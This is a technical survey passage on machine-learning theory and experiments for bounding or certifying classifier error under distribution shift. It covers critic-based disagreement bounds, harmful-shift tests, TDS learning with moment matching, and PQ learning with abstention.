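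This holds by definition, since Δ(h, f) is just another name for the rise in error. Nobody can compute it without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace f with a **critic**, a second classifier h′ that they train to make Δ(h, h′) as large as possible. They assume that the correct rule does not disagree with the model more sharply than the critic does:

Δ(h, f) ≤ Δ(h, h′)

It follows at once that

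ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h′)

The assumption stands where λ stood. The proof of Theorem 2 goes through h*, whose mistakes λ covers. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, give the version that keeps this detour:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h, h*) + λ

Rosenfeld and Garg compare h with the correct rule itself, so their bound doesn't need λ. But the correct rule may lie outside the critic's class, so they have to assume that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the correct rule's. If the error of h rises from 0.08 to 0.30, the correct rule's discrepancy is 0.22, and any critic with a discrepancy of at least 0.22 satisfies this assumption, however many inputs it mislabels.

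They defend the assumption by arguing that training fits the critic to disagree with h, whereas nobody chose the correct labels in response to h. They also point out that if correct labels were regularly the worst possible ones, models would score 0% on new data. Unlabelled data cannot confirm this judgement about the world, but some such judgement is unavoidable. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so stating it separately helps only because a developer can then consider whether a simple rule could disagree with the model as much as the correct labels do.

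A critic that doesn't reach the maximum discrepancy in its class also gives a valid bound, as long as its discrepancy is no smaller than that of the correct rule. By contrast, if a search fails to find the best domain classifier, the estimate of d is too low to guarantee a bound.

### Training the critic

Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics. Some take the network's features as input, and others take its **logits**, the scores the network computes for each category before picking the highest.

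Training has to make the critic agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. A count of agreements changes in jumps, so training needs a smooth loss for each aim. For agreement they use the standard cross-entropy loss, −ln q_y, where y is the answer of h and q_y is the probability that the critic gives it. For disagreement they propose

ℓ_dis = log₂( 1 + exp( s_y − average of the other scores ) )

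where s_y is the critic's score for y. If the critic also answers y, then s_y is at least as high as the average of the other scores, and the loss is at least 1. It is never negative. The average loss on the target is therefore never below the share of target inputs on which the critic agrees with h, so pushing the loss down forces disagreement up.

Some earlier work negated the cross-entropy and minimized ln q_y, which has no lower limit. A critic can make the total loss arbitrarily low by giving y a probability close enough to zero on a few inputs while agreeing with h on all the others. In Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison, this loss produced much smaller discrepancies than theirs did.

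### The sample term

The last step allows for finite samples. With n_S labelled source examples and n_T unlabelled target inputs that played no part in training the critic, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, given the assumption:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, h′) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_S · n_T) )

The hats mark values measured on the samples. The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The square root has a factor of 4 because each source example counts twice, once for the error of h and once for the disagreement with the critic.

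Suppose a model has a source error of 0.08, and the critic disagrees with it on 30% of target inputs and 5% of source inputs. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.01:

- Δ̂ = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25
- sample term = √(50,000 × 4.605 / 200,000,000) ≈ 0.034
- bound = 0.08 + 0.25 + 0.034 ≈ 0.36

The VC dimension doesn't appear because this bound measures only one pair of classifiers and relies on the assumption to cover all other labellings. For the earlier case of 5,000 product reviews per domain and δ = 0.05, the term is 0.039, while the correction in Theorem 2 is 9.7. The term still matters for small samples. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's targets had only 68 inputs, which adds at least 0.18 to the bound at δ = 0.01.

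### Domains that a classifier can separate perfectly

If some classifier separates source from target without error, ½d is 1 and Theorem 2 is vacuous, but the critic's bound may not be. Suppose source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs are uniform on [1, 2]. H is the class of thresholds, and the learner has found h_0.5, which makes no source errors. The thresholds h_1 and h_2 disagree on every target input and no source input, so ½d = 1.

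The model h_0.5 returns 0 for every target input. A threshold can disagree with it there only by lying above 1, and it then also disagrees on the source inputs between 0.5 and 1. The best critic is h_2, with a discrepancy of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the target error is at most 0.5. (The one-rival divergence from the previous section is also 0.5 here, but that bound adds λ.)

The bound fails if the correct label is 1 for every target input, because h_0.5 is then always wrong. The correct labeling rule in this case returns 1 below 0.5, 0 between 0.5 and 1, and 1 again above 1. Its discrepancy is 1, and no threshold has a discrepancy that large, so the assumption excludes this rule as too complicated.

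Suppose instead that all the source labels are 1 and the learner chooses h_1. The critic h_2 agrees with h_1 on every source input and disagrees on every target input, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is vacuous. It should be vacuous, because both thresholds fit the source data equally well, and if h_2 is correct, h_1 is wrong on every target input.

### How often the bound held

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets, covering objects, satellite pictures and tissue slides. The targets included corrupted images, later years, other hospitals and drawings in place of photographs. They compared it with four estimators that predict accuracy from the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer:

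- *Average confidence* takes the mean confidence on the target as the predicted accuracy.
- *Difference of confidences*, the method that Guillory and colleagues tested, subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the source accuracy.
- *Average thresholded confidence*, which Garg and other colleagues published in 2022, finds the cut-off that makes the share of source examples above it equal to the source accuracy. The share of target inputs above the same cut-off is the predicted accuracy.
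- *Confidence optimal transport* matches the model's predicted probabilities on the target to the labels in the source, and predicts more errors the further apart they are.

The table covers networks that were not trained to hide which domain an input came from. Coverage is the share of shifts in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

| Method | Average size of the prediction error | Coverage | Average overestimate of accuracy when not covered |
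|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12.2% | 0.118 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.105 | 16.7% | 0.122 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30.0% | 0.084 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.069 | 25.6% | 0.085 |
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100% | – |
| Critic on logits | 0.150 | 98.9% | 0.001 |
| Critic on logits, no sample term | 0.083 | 75.6% | 0.072 |

With δ = 0.01, the bound is allowed to fail in about 1% of cases, and the logit version failed about that often. However, it was off by 15 percentage points on average, over twice as much as the best estimator. That estimator had a coverage of 30%, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors fell equally on both sides, so even the best estimator usually overestimated accuracy. The estimators' overestimates also grew as the true accuracy fell.

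A developer could instead make an estimator cautious by subtracting a fixed margin from its predictions. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, choosing each margin on all but one dataset and testing it on the remaining one. With a margin meant to give 95% coverage, confidence optimal transport reached 94.4% with an average error of 0.140, slightly lower than the critic's 0.150. But when it overestimated accuracy, it did so by 6.5 points on average, compared with 0.1 points for the critic. Choosing the margin also requires labelled data from shifts that resemble the new one.

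Anyone who later obtains target labels can check the assumption for a particular shift. If the measured target error is so far below the bound that sampling error cannot explain the gap, the assumption must have held. Rosenfeld and Garg ran this check on targets with at least 500 inputs, allowing a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake. They confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts with features and 25.7% with logits. The check was inconclusive for the other shifts.

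The feature and logit versions give different bounds because their critics come from classes of different richness. A critic with fewer inputs finds less disagreement, which lowers the bound but makes the assumption harder to satisfy. When Rosenfeld and Garg reduced the features to a few principal components, the directions in which they vary most, the bound eventually became invalid for many shifts. The training record is a rough guide to whether a critic has enough features. With enough, it quickly reaches its highest agreement with the model on the source, but with too few it gets there slowly and erratically. No theorem gives the point at which the class becomes too small.

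### Features trained to hide the domain

For networks with domain-adversarial training, the coverage of the logit version fell to 75%. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected trouble here, because a critic doubles as a domain classifier. Label an input "target" if h and the critic disagree on it, and "source" if they agree. The balanced accuracy of this rule is

½ · (1 − ε_S(h, h′) + ε_T(h, h′)) = ½ · (1 + Δ(h, h′))

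A critic with a discrepancy of 0.25 thus separates the domains with 62.5% accuracy. Domain-adversarial training is designed to make the domains hard to separate in this way. If no critic can separate them with more than 55% accuracy, none can have a discrepancy above 0.10, whatever the correct labels are.

In the earlier example with the shifted target, the features have the same distribution in both domains after the shift, so every critic has a discrepancy of 0. A classifier with no source errors therefore gets a bound of 0, apart from the sample term, even though its target error is 1.

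On the real datasets, the failures were milder. When the logit version missed, it overestimated accuracy by 5.3 points on average. Average thresholded confidence covered only 18.3% of these shifts and overestimated accuracy by 10 points when it missed. The critic on full features still covered all of these shifts, with an average error of 0.19.

### Inputs that both domains share

Mishra and Liu look at inputs that are common in both domains. A critic gains nothing by disagreeing with h on an input that is equally common in each, because this raises its disagreement on the source as much as on the target. Training still pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with h on such inputs. In simulations with 4,000 artificial datasets, critics began to disagree with the model on source inputs as the overlap between domains grew, and the bounds became more pessimistic than necessary.

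As a remedy, they train the critic with each target input's disagreement loss multiplied by a domain classifier's probability that the input came from the target. An input that looks typical of the source then contributes little to the loss, so the critic can agree with h on it.

To justify ignoring the overlap, they assume that h's mistakes on shared inputs make up no larger a share of the target than of the source. This assumption can fail when the mix of inputs changes. For example, newsletters might make up 5% of source mail and 20% of target mail. If a filter misjudges all of them, they add 15 percentage points more to the target error than to the source error, even though they appear in both domains.

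On most of the same image datasets and a collection of online comments, the change cut the average error of the logit version from 0.153 to 0.119, but coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%. With δ = 0.01, the bound should fail about 1% of the time, and it failed 6.6% of the time. The misses were small, averaging 2.9 points, so the bound is closer to a good cautious estimate than to a guarantee. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overstates the overlap.

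### A test for harmful shift

A critic can also warn that a deployed model may be wrong on new data. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, ask whether models that fit the source data can disagree with the deployed model on new inputs. If they can, the source data do not determine the correct labels for those inputs, and the deployed model may be wrong. Their test, the Detectron, works on as few as ten unlabelled inputs.

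1. Train a critic of the same type as the deployed model to fit the labelled source data and to disagree with the model on the N new inputs. All N disagreements together count for less than one source example, so fitting the source comes first.
2. Set aside the new inputs on which the critic disagreed, and train another critic on the rest. Stop after at most five critics, and record the share of the N inputs on which any of them disagreed.
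3. Repeat both steps 100 times with N unseen source inputs in place of the new ones. This shows how much disagreement critics can produce when nothing has shifted.
4. Raise the alarm if the share for the new inputs is higher than 95% of the shares from the source.

The test measures disagreement on the same inputs that the critics trained on, which inflates the disagreement. Disagreement in the comparison runs is inflated in the same way, so the false alarm rate stays at 5%, and the developer doesn't have to split a tiny sample in two. A second version of the test averages the probabilities of the model and its critics, and compares how uncertain these averages are on new inputs and on source inputs.

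Thresholds show that the result of such a test depends on whether critics that fit the source data can disagree with the model on the new inputs. Let the source inputs again lie between 0 and 1, and the new ones between 1 and 1.2. If h_0.5 is the correct rule for the source, every threshold that fits the source data well returns 0 for all the new inputs. The critics cannot disagree, so the test raises no alarm even though every new input lies outside the training range. If instead all source labels are 1 and the model is h_1, the critic h_1.2 fits the source and disagrees with the model on every new input.

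Ginsberg and colleagues tried the test on three shifts that lower accuracy: a second collection of photographs gathered to match CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images; tissue slides from a different hospital; and heart disease records from health systems in different countries. The table shows how often each of several tests detected the shift at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Test | Photos, N = 10 | Photos, N = 50 | Slides, N = 10 | Slides, N = 50 | Heart, N = 10 | Heart, N = 50 |
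|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics, uncertainty | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |
| Critics, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Ordinary ensemble, uncertainty | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% | 13% | 64% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, learned features | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |

The ordinary ensemble is several networks trained on the source without being pushed to disagree. With ten photographs, the critics' lead over this ensemble is within the margin of error, about 5 points for each figure. With ten tissue slides, the lead is very large. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on this test rather than others because it needs little tuning and performs best on samples of under 100.

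All three shifts were harmful, so these figures measure how often the test detects a harmful shift, not how often it correctly raises no alarm for a harmless one. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test can miss harmful shifts when the deployed model comes from too simple a class. The critics come from the same class, which may not contain the rule that would reveal the model's mistakes. Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption fails for the same reason when the critic's class is too small.

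### Whether training finds the largest disagreement

Both methods need a critic that disagrees with the model as much as possible. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* proves that the losses used by Rosenfeld and Garg and by Ginsberg and colleagues can fail to produce such a critic when there are three or more categories, even if data is unlimited and the critic can represent any rule.

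If an input is w times as common in the target as in the source, a critic raises the discrepancy by disagreeing with h on it whenever w is above 1. The loss that Ginsberg and colleagues use rewards the critic for spreading probability evenly over all the categories that h did not choose. If training gives agreement and disagreement equal weight, the best critic under this loss gives h's answer a probability of 1/(1 + w) and divides the rest equally. With ten categories and w = 3, that is 25% for h's answer and about 8% for each of the other nine. h's answer is still the most probable, so the critic agrees when it should disagree, and it starts to disagree only when w exceeds 9. With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and the same ten categories, the critic switches at w = 1.8, which is closer to the correct threshold of 1 but still too high. With two categories, both losses make the critic switch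 at 1.

If the critic disagrees with h too little, the discrepancy is too small, and the bound looks tight but may be false. The paper proposes another loss for disagreement, −ln(1 − q_y), which penalizes only q_y, the probability the critic gives to h's answer. The best value of q_y is still 1/(1 + w), but the critic can now give all the remaining probability to one other category, which then gets the highest probability whenever w is above 1.

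The paper's proof that minimizing the new loss always maximizes the discrepancy has a gap when there are more than two categories, because it assumes that the most probable category has a probability above one half. With three categories and w = 1.5, a critic that gives a probability of 0.4 to h's answer and 0.3 to each of the others minimizes the loss and still agrees with h. Minimizing the new loss can therefore give the right answer but does not guarantee it, whereas minimizing the earlier losses necessarily gives the wrong answer on some inputs.

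In a repeat of Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, the new loss did find more disagreement, giving the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For networks with domain-adversarial training, the number of false bounds fell from 13 to 6. With either loss, though, bounds with a small δ failed more often than their guarantee allows.

The larger discrepancies also make the bounds looser. The table gives examples for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. Each row is a single run, so the individual values are rough.

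| Target | True error | Bound, Ginsberg and colleagues' loss | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second collection of photos | 0.093 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.287 |
| Pixelated images | 0.320 | 0.281 | 0.479 | 0.769 |
| CIFAR-100 with altered contrast | 0.330 | 0.481 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
| Second collection, half the photos attacked | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.202 | 0.285 |

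The new loss raises the discrepancy, while Mishra and Liu's correction lowers it. The higher value is safer for a guarantee because it makes Rosenfeld and Garg's assumption easier to satisfy. Mishra and Liu's lower value depends on their further assumption about the overlap.

The attack in the last row changes each pixel of the photos by at most 4/255 of its range, with the changes chosen to push the true error above the bound. All three bounds then fail. The argument for the assumption doesn't apply here, because it relied on nobody choosing the target in response to the model. Across all the attacks, the new loss gave the fewest false bounds.

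The new loss also improved the test for harmful shift. Using heart records with five levels of severity, the researchers measured how often the test ranked a shifted sample as more suspicious than an unshifted one. With ten records per sample, it did so 82% of the time using Ginsberg and colleagues' loss and 91% using the new one. With 20 records, the rates were 91% and 98%. With 50, the test ranked almost every pair correctly using either loss.

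## Tests that certify a classifier on new data or refuse to

No theorem ensures that training finds a critic with enough disagreement, so the bound in the previous section can fail without warning. Researchers in computational learning theory have looked for algorithms with a guarantee and a running time that they can prove, and they make this possible by letting the algorithm decline to answer.

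Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a version in which the algorithm accepts or rejects a whole target domain. In **TDS learning**, as they call it, the learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier h. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

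- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the target error of h is at most ε, a level that the user chooses in advance.
- **Completeness:** if the source and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

In the basic version, one classifier in H labels every input in both domains correctly, so λ is 0. The source inputs follow a known distribution, such as the standard Gaussian or one where each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Soundness must hold for every distribution of target inputs.

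Completeness rules out learners that always reject. But it guarantees acceptance only when the input distribution has not changed at all, so a learner may reject after a harmless shift. If a provider's test rejects a new inbox, the inbox probably differs from the training mail, but the filter may still classify every message in the inbox correctly.

The classical bound already gives a learner that can accept or refuse new data. It estimates the divergence between the training data and the new data, and accepts if the divergence is small. But Klivans and colleagues point out that all known algorithms for computing the divergence take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. Checking whether the two distributions are equal takes a sample that grows exponentially with the number of features. The learner therefore has to check a weaker property that still guarantees a low error.

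### The disagreement region

Suppose each input is a point in the plane, the source inputs follow the standard Gaussian distribution, and H contains the linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. The Gaussian distribution is the same in every direction, so two such classifiers disagree on a share of source inputs equal to the angle between them divided by 180°. If the learned classifier has a source error of at most 0.5%, the correct boundary is within 0.9° of the learned one.

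Every line within 0.9° of the learned boundary is still a candidate. These lines sweep out two opposite wedges, each 1.8° wide, which contain 3.6/360 = 1% of source inputs. The wedges are the **disagreement region**. Outside them, all candidates give the same answer, which is right because one candidate is the correct rule. The target error is therefore at most the share of target inputs inside the wedges. The learner can count those inputs without labels, and it rejects if there are too many.

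| Target inputs | Share in the wedges | ½d | Upper limit on target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the source | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| All at one point 10 units from the origin, at right angles to the learned boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All at one point on the learned boundary, 1 unit from the origin | 100% | 1 | 100%, so the learner rejects |

In the second row, the chance that a source input lies as far out as the target point is about 2 in 10²², so no training set would contain anything like it. The classifier's answer is still certain, although Theorem 2 is vacuous. In the third row, the target point lies among the training data, but the learner can't determine which side of the correct boundary it is on.

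The certainty in the second row depends on assuming that the correct boundary is a straight line everywhere. Only about four source inputs in a million lie more than 5 units from the origin, so if the boundary bent there, an ordinary training set would probably not show it.

With more features, the boundary can tilt in more directions, and an accuracy of 0.9° is no longer enough. An input belongs to the region if its distance from the learned boundary is at most 0.0157 (the sine of 0.9°) times its distance from the origin. With 10,000 features, a typical source input is about 100 units from the origin, so the region extends about 1.57 units to each side of the boundary. It then contains 88% of source inputs, and the learner would reject even without a shift. To prevent this, Klivans and colleagues locate the boundary to within an angle that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number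 of features. The number of labelled source examples needed then grows as (n/ε)^1.5, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Matching moments

The method fails when the learner can't locate the boundary from the training data. Suppose the boundary could lie anywhere, and the correct one is 4.75 units from the origin, with only one source input in a million beyond it. A sample of 4,000 will almost certainly contain just one label, so the learner can't tell which direction the boundary lies in. It can still output the classifier that always gives this label, as long as few target inputs would lie beyond the boundary whichever direction it lies in.

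**Moments**, which are averages of products of features such as x₁² or x₁x₂³, can confirm this. The moments of degree 4 determine the average fourth power of an input's position along any direction, which is 3 for the standard Gaussian. If the target's moments match the Gaussian's, at most 3/4.75⁴ ≈ 0.6% of target inputs can lie more than 4.75 units out in any direction, since a larger share would push the average above 3. The same argument gives a limit of 4.4% with moments of degree 2 and 0.13% with moments of degree 6. Klivans and colleagues use moments up to a degree proportional to log(1/ε) when one label dominates the source sample. They use the disagreement region when both labels are common enough.

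Moment matching also works as a general method:

1. Compute the target sample's moments up to a fixed degree, and reject if any of them differs noticeably from the source's.
2. Otherwise, fit a polynomial to the source labels, coded as −1 and 1, and output its sign.

The squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the data's moments. If the source and target moments match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The correct rule is not a polynomial, but in many classes every rule lies between two polynomials whose average squared gap on the source is small. The fitted polynomial is close to both on the source, so it is also close to both on the target, and therefore to the correct rule between them.

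The main drawback is the number of moments. With 100 features, there are 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and about 47 trillion up to degree 10. The test is also strict. It would reject the distant target in the table above, which the disagreement-region test accepts, because the target's average squared position along one direction is 100 instead of 1.

### Run times and classes out of reach

The table gives the main results of Klivans and colleagues. O(·) hides constant factors and, in the third row, logarithmic ones.

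| Class H | Source inputs | Cost with n features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Gaussian | Time polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| Linear, any boundary, λ = 0 | Gaussian | Time n^O(log 1/ε) |
| Linear, any boundary, any λ | Gaussian or yes-or-no features | Time n^O(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s nodes | Yes-or-no features | Time n^O(log(s/ε)) |
| Monotone rules | Yes-or-no features | At least 2^(0.04n) examples |
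| Convex regions | Gaussian | At least 2^(0.04n) examples |

For ε = 0.1, log(1/ε) is about 2.3 while 1/ε² is 100, so the second and third rows differ greatly. In *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (2024), the same three researchers prove that even the second row can't be improved to polynomial for algorithms that use their data only through averages, which include many forms of gradient descent. The obstacle arises when one label is very rare in the source.

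For the classes in the last two rows, if ε and δ are at most 0.1 and n is large enough, every TDS learner needs exponentially many examples from at least one of the domains. At n = 1,000, that would be about a trillion examples. Ordinary learning of the same classes takes far less time, roughly 2^√n for a fixed accuracy.

Monotone rules, in which turning a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the answer from 1 to 0, are difficult for a reason similar to the one in the billion-cell example. Suppose the target inputs are drawn uniformly from a hidden random set that is exponentially large but still a tiny part of the input space. Until some target input appears twice, the target sample looks like one from the source, so the learner has to accept. Monotonicity links the labels of two inputs only if one has a 1 wherever the other does, which is rare for random inputs. A monotone rule can therefore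 label the hidden set in any pattern while changing almost no labels elsewhere, and the learner can't infer the pattern from the source data.

### Accepting harmless shifts

Moment matching can reject because of a negligible change. Suppose one target input in a million lies 100 units from the origin, and the rest follow the source distribution. This changes any classifier's error by at most one in a million. But the outliers add 100⁴/10⁶ = 100 to the average fourth power, which is 3 under the source distribution, so the test rejects if its sample is large enough to contain the outliers at about their true rate.

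In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) developed the first tolerant learners, which also accept when the total variation distance is at most a constant multiple of ε. Their method requires only that the average of any squared low-degree polynomial is not much larger on the target than on the source, rather than that the moments match. If some polynomial violates this, nearly all the target inputs where its square is very large are outliers. The algorithm removes these inputs and checks again.

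A large shift can also be harmless. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) test only for differences that could make the learned classifier h less accurate. Their localized discrepancy, like the one-rival divergences described earlier, compares h with rivals, but only those in a chosen neighbourhood of h that contains the correct rule. A smaller neighbourhood makes testing easier, but training then has to produce an h closer to the correct rule.

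One of their tests covers regions enclosed by several linear boundaries. They prove that if h rarely disagrees with the correct rule on Gaussian source inputs, its boundary is close to the correct one, so the test only has to check that target inputs don't concentrate near that boundary. It accepts a wide range of targets that may be far from the source, including some with several separate clusters. The test is separate from training and runs in polynomial time, so a customer with small computers could test a classifier that a company trained on large ones.

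Chandrasekaran and colleagues also weakened the condition on polynomials. Let f be the correct rule, with labels 0 and 1, and let p and q be polynomials with p ≤ f ≤ q everywhere. The disagreement between h and f is the average of the left-hand side of

h·(1 − f) + (1 − h)·f ≤ h·(1 − p) + (1 − h)·q

and the right-hand side exceeds the left by at most q − p. The average of the right-hand side depends only on the moments and on the **Chow parameters**, which are averages of the same products of features multiplied by h(x). If both match between the domains, the target disagreement is at most the source disagreement plus the average gap between p and q on the source. The original method needed a small average *squared* gap, which can require polynomials of a much higher degree.

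These results concern classifiers much simpler than modern networks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for neural networks. The networks it covers predict numbers instead of categories. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial if the source inputs are bounded and their distribution meets a further condition.

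### The error that no test can rule out

When no classifier in H labels both domains correctly, soundness can only guarantee a target error of at most a multiple of λ, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that an error of order λ is unavoidable. The argument below ignores the small probability of failure.

1. Let the source labels follow a rule f in H, and let the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs. By completeness, the learner has to accept.
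2. If the target labels also follow f, then λ = 0, and soundness requires that h disagrees with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
3. If the target labels are all reversed, then λ = 1, as in the earlier threshold example. The learner sees the same data and returns the same h, which is now wrong on at least 1 − ε of target inputs.
4. A guarantee of the form cλ + ε therefore requires c + ε ≥ 1 − ε, so c is at least 1 − 2ε. ∎

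The learner can thus accept a classifier that is wrong about almost every target input. Its guarantee still holds but is vacuous because λ is 1. Klivans and colleagues call the construction contrived because its source data give no useful information about the target's labels. A developer who relies on an acceptance still has to assume λ is small.

Researchers have since reduced the multiple of λ. The general moment-matching method of Klivans and colleagues guarantees an error of at most 32λ + ε. The Chow-parameter test guarantees at most λ plus the lowest source error in H, plus ε. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the source error term, leaving λ + ε. If the two domains are identical and the best classifier is wrong on 1.5% of inputs, then λ = 0.03, and the three bounds are 96%, 4.5% and 3%, plus ε.

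Stavropoulos replaces the source error and the divergence with one quantity, the **shift multiaccuracy error**:

M(h) = sup ( ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(f) ) over all f in H

Applied to the ideal joint classifier h*, the definition gives ε_T(h, h*) ≤ ε_S(h*) + M(h). By the triangle inequality, the target error of h is at most ε_T(h*) + ε_T(h, h*), so

ε_T(h) ≤ λ + M(h)

M(h) depends on source labels and target inputs but not on target labels, so a learner can try to minimise it directly, though this is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels. For linear classifiers and Gaussian source inputs, Stavropoulos derives a lower bound of n^Ω(1/ε) on the complexity of algorithms that use only averages, where Ω(·) hides a constant factor.

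### Abstaining on single inputs

An earlier model lets the classifier decline individual inputs instead of a whole domain. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, call it **PQ learning**, after their letters for the source and target distributions. The learner outputs a classifier h and a rule for when to abstain. It has to meet two criteria with high probability, assuming that a single rule in H is correct in both domains:

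- On the target, the probability that h answers and is wrong is at most ε.
- On the source, the probability that h abstains is at most ε.

The second criterion concerns the source because no useful limit on abstentions can hold for every target. If the target has nothing in common with the source, the learner may have to abstain on all of it. The abstention rate on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most the total variation distance between the two. Abstentions are also limited on inputs that are not much more common in the target than in the source. For example, if a filter abstains on 1% of source mail, its abstentions on messages that are at most five times as common in the target make up at most 5% of target mail.

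Their algorithm, Rejectron, works much like the critic-based test for harmful shift:

1. Train h on the labelled source examples.
2. Search H for a classifier c that agrees with h on every source example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the target sample, counting only inputs that h still answers.
3. Abstain wherever c and h disagree, and repeat until no such c exists.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the search ends, the inputs that h answers incorrectly make up at most a share ε of the target sample. If they made up more, the search could have continued with the correct rule as c, since that rule also agrees with h on the source examples. The algorithm never abstains on a source example it has seen, so with enough examples it rarely abstains on new source examples.

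Suppose H contains the classifiers that return 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it. If the source inputs labelled 1 run from 0.4 to 0.6, and the nearest ones labelled 0 are at 0.35 and 0.65, the label is uncertain only between 0.35 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.65. An input at 50 must have the label 0, even though it is far from the training data. If no source input has the label 1, the correct interval could lie in any gap between source inputs. The learner then abstains on the gaps that contain many target inputs and answers 0 elsewhere. It has to see the target inputs to know which gaps those are.

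The guarantee on the target sample holds even if an adversary chooses the inputs after seeing the training data, h and the algorithm's code. For example, a spammer who finds one message that the filter misclassifies could send thousands of copies. A filter that checks each message separately would let them all through, but Rejectron would find a classifier that labels the message differently and abstain on every copy. The guarantee would also cover the pixel attack that broke the critic bounds, if H contains the correct rule and the search for c is exact.

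Goldwasser and colleagues tried a variant that ignores the source labels and searches for pairs of classifiers, as the H∆H-divergence does. They trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. The variant abstained mostly on capitals, and accuracy on the remaining letters was high.

With m examples from each domain and a class of VC dimension V, Rejectron's target error is at most 2ε* and its source abstention rate at most ε*, where

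ε* = √( 8V·ln(2m) / m ) + 8·ln(16/δ) / m

For linear classifiers on 200 features, ε* falls to 0.05 only at about 11 million examples per domain. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the dependence on √(V/m) is unavoidable, apart from logarithmic factors. In ordinary learning without label noise, the error shrinks faster, as V/m.

Label noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best joint classifier is wrong on a share η of inputs in each domain, no learner can guarantee a total of error and abstention below the order of √η, which is 0.1 for η = 0.01. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, quantify the trade-off. If the learner may abstain on a share r of source inputs, their limit on the error among answered target inputs is

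ε_T(h*) + ( ε_S(h*) + lowest source error in H ) / r + ε

If all three errors are 1%, the limit is 21% for r = 0.1 and 11% for r = 0.2, apart from ε.

### What it costs to decide where to abstain

Rejectron must find the classifier in H with the fewest errors on an arbitrary labelled sample, which is computationally hard even for linear classifiers. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) reduces this requirement. Its algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, trains domain classifiers that almost never mistake a source input for a target input, and abstains on any input they label as target.

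It first splits the inputs by h's answer. A four-point example shows why. The source contains two opposite points on a circle, u and −u, and the target contains these and another opposite pair, v and −v. H consists of the linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v, so the learner should abstain on the second pair. But any classifier in H gives opposite points opposite answers, so none can separate one pair from the other. After the split, each group contains one point from each pair, and a classifier in H can separate those two points.

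Kalai and Kanade also prove that PQ learning is exactly as hard as learning with this kind of one-sided error. It appears to be harder than ordinary learning with clean labels but easier than learning with arbitrarily noisy ones. Parity rules, which depend on whether the number of 1s among certain features is odd, are easy to PQ learn, although no efficient method is known for learning them from noisy labels. Conjunctions, which require several features all to be 1, are easy to learn without shift, but an efficient PQ learner for them would solve the long-standing open problem of efficiently learning DNF formulas, which return 1 if at least one of several conjunctions holds.

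Knowing the source distribution makes efficient algorithms possible. Goel and colleagues gave the first ones for linear classifiers and decision trees. The 2026 work on Chow filtering gives an algorithm for DNF formulas with s conjunctions on uniform yes-or-no features. It runs in time n^O(log² s), whereas the exponent previously grew roughly as √s. The algorithm looks for a polynomial whose average over the target inputs to which h gives a particular answer is far larger than the corresponding average on the source. It then abstains on inputs where the polynomial is very large.

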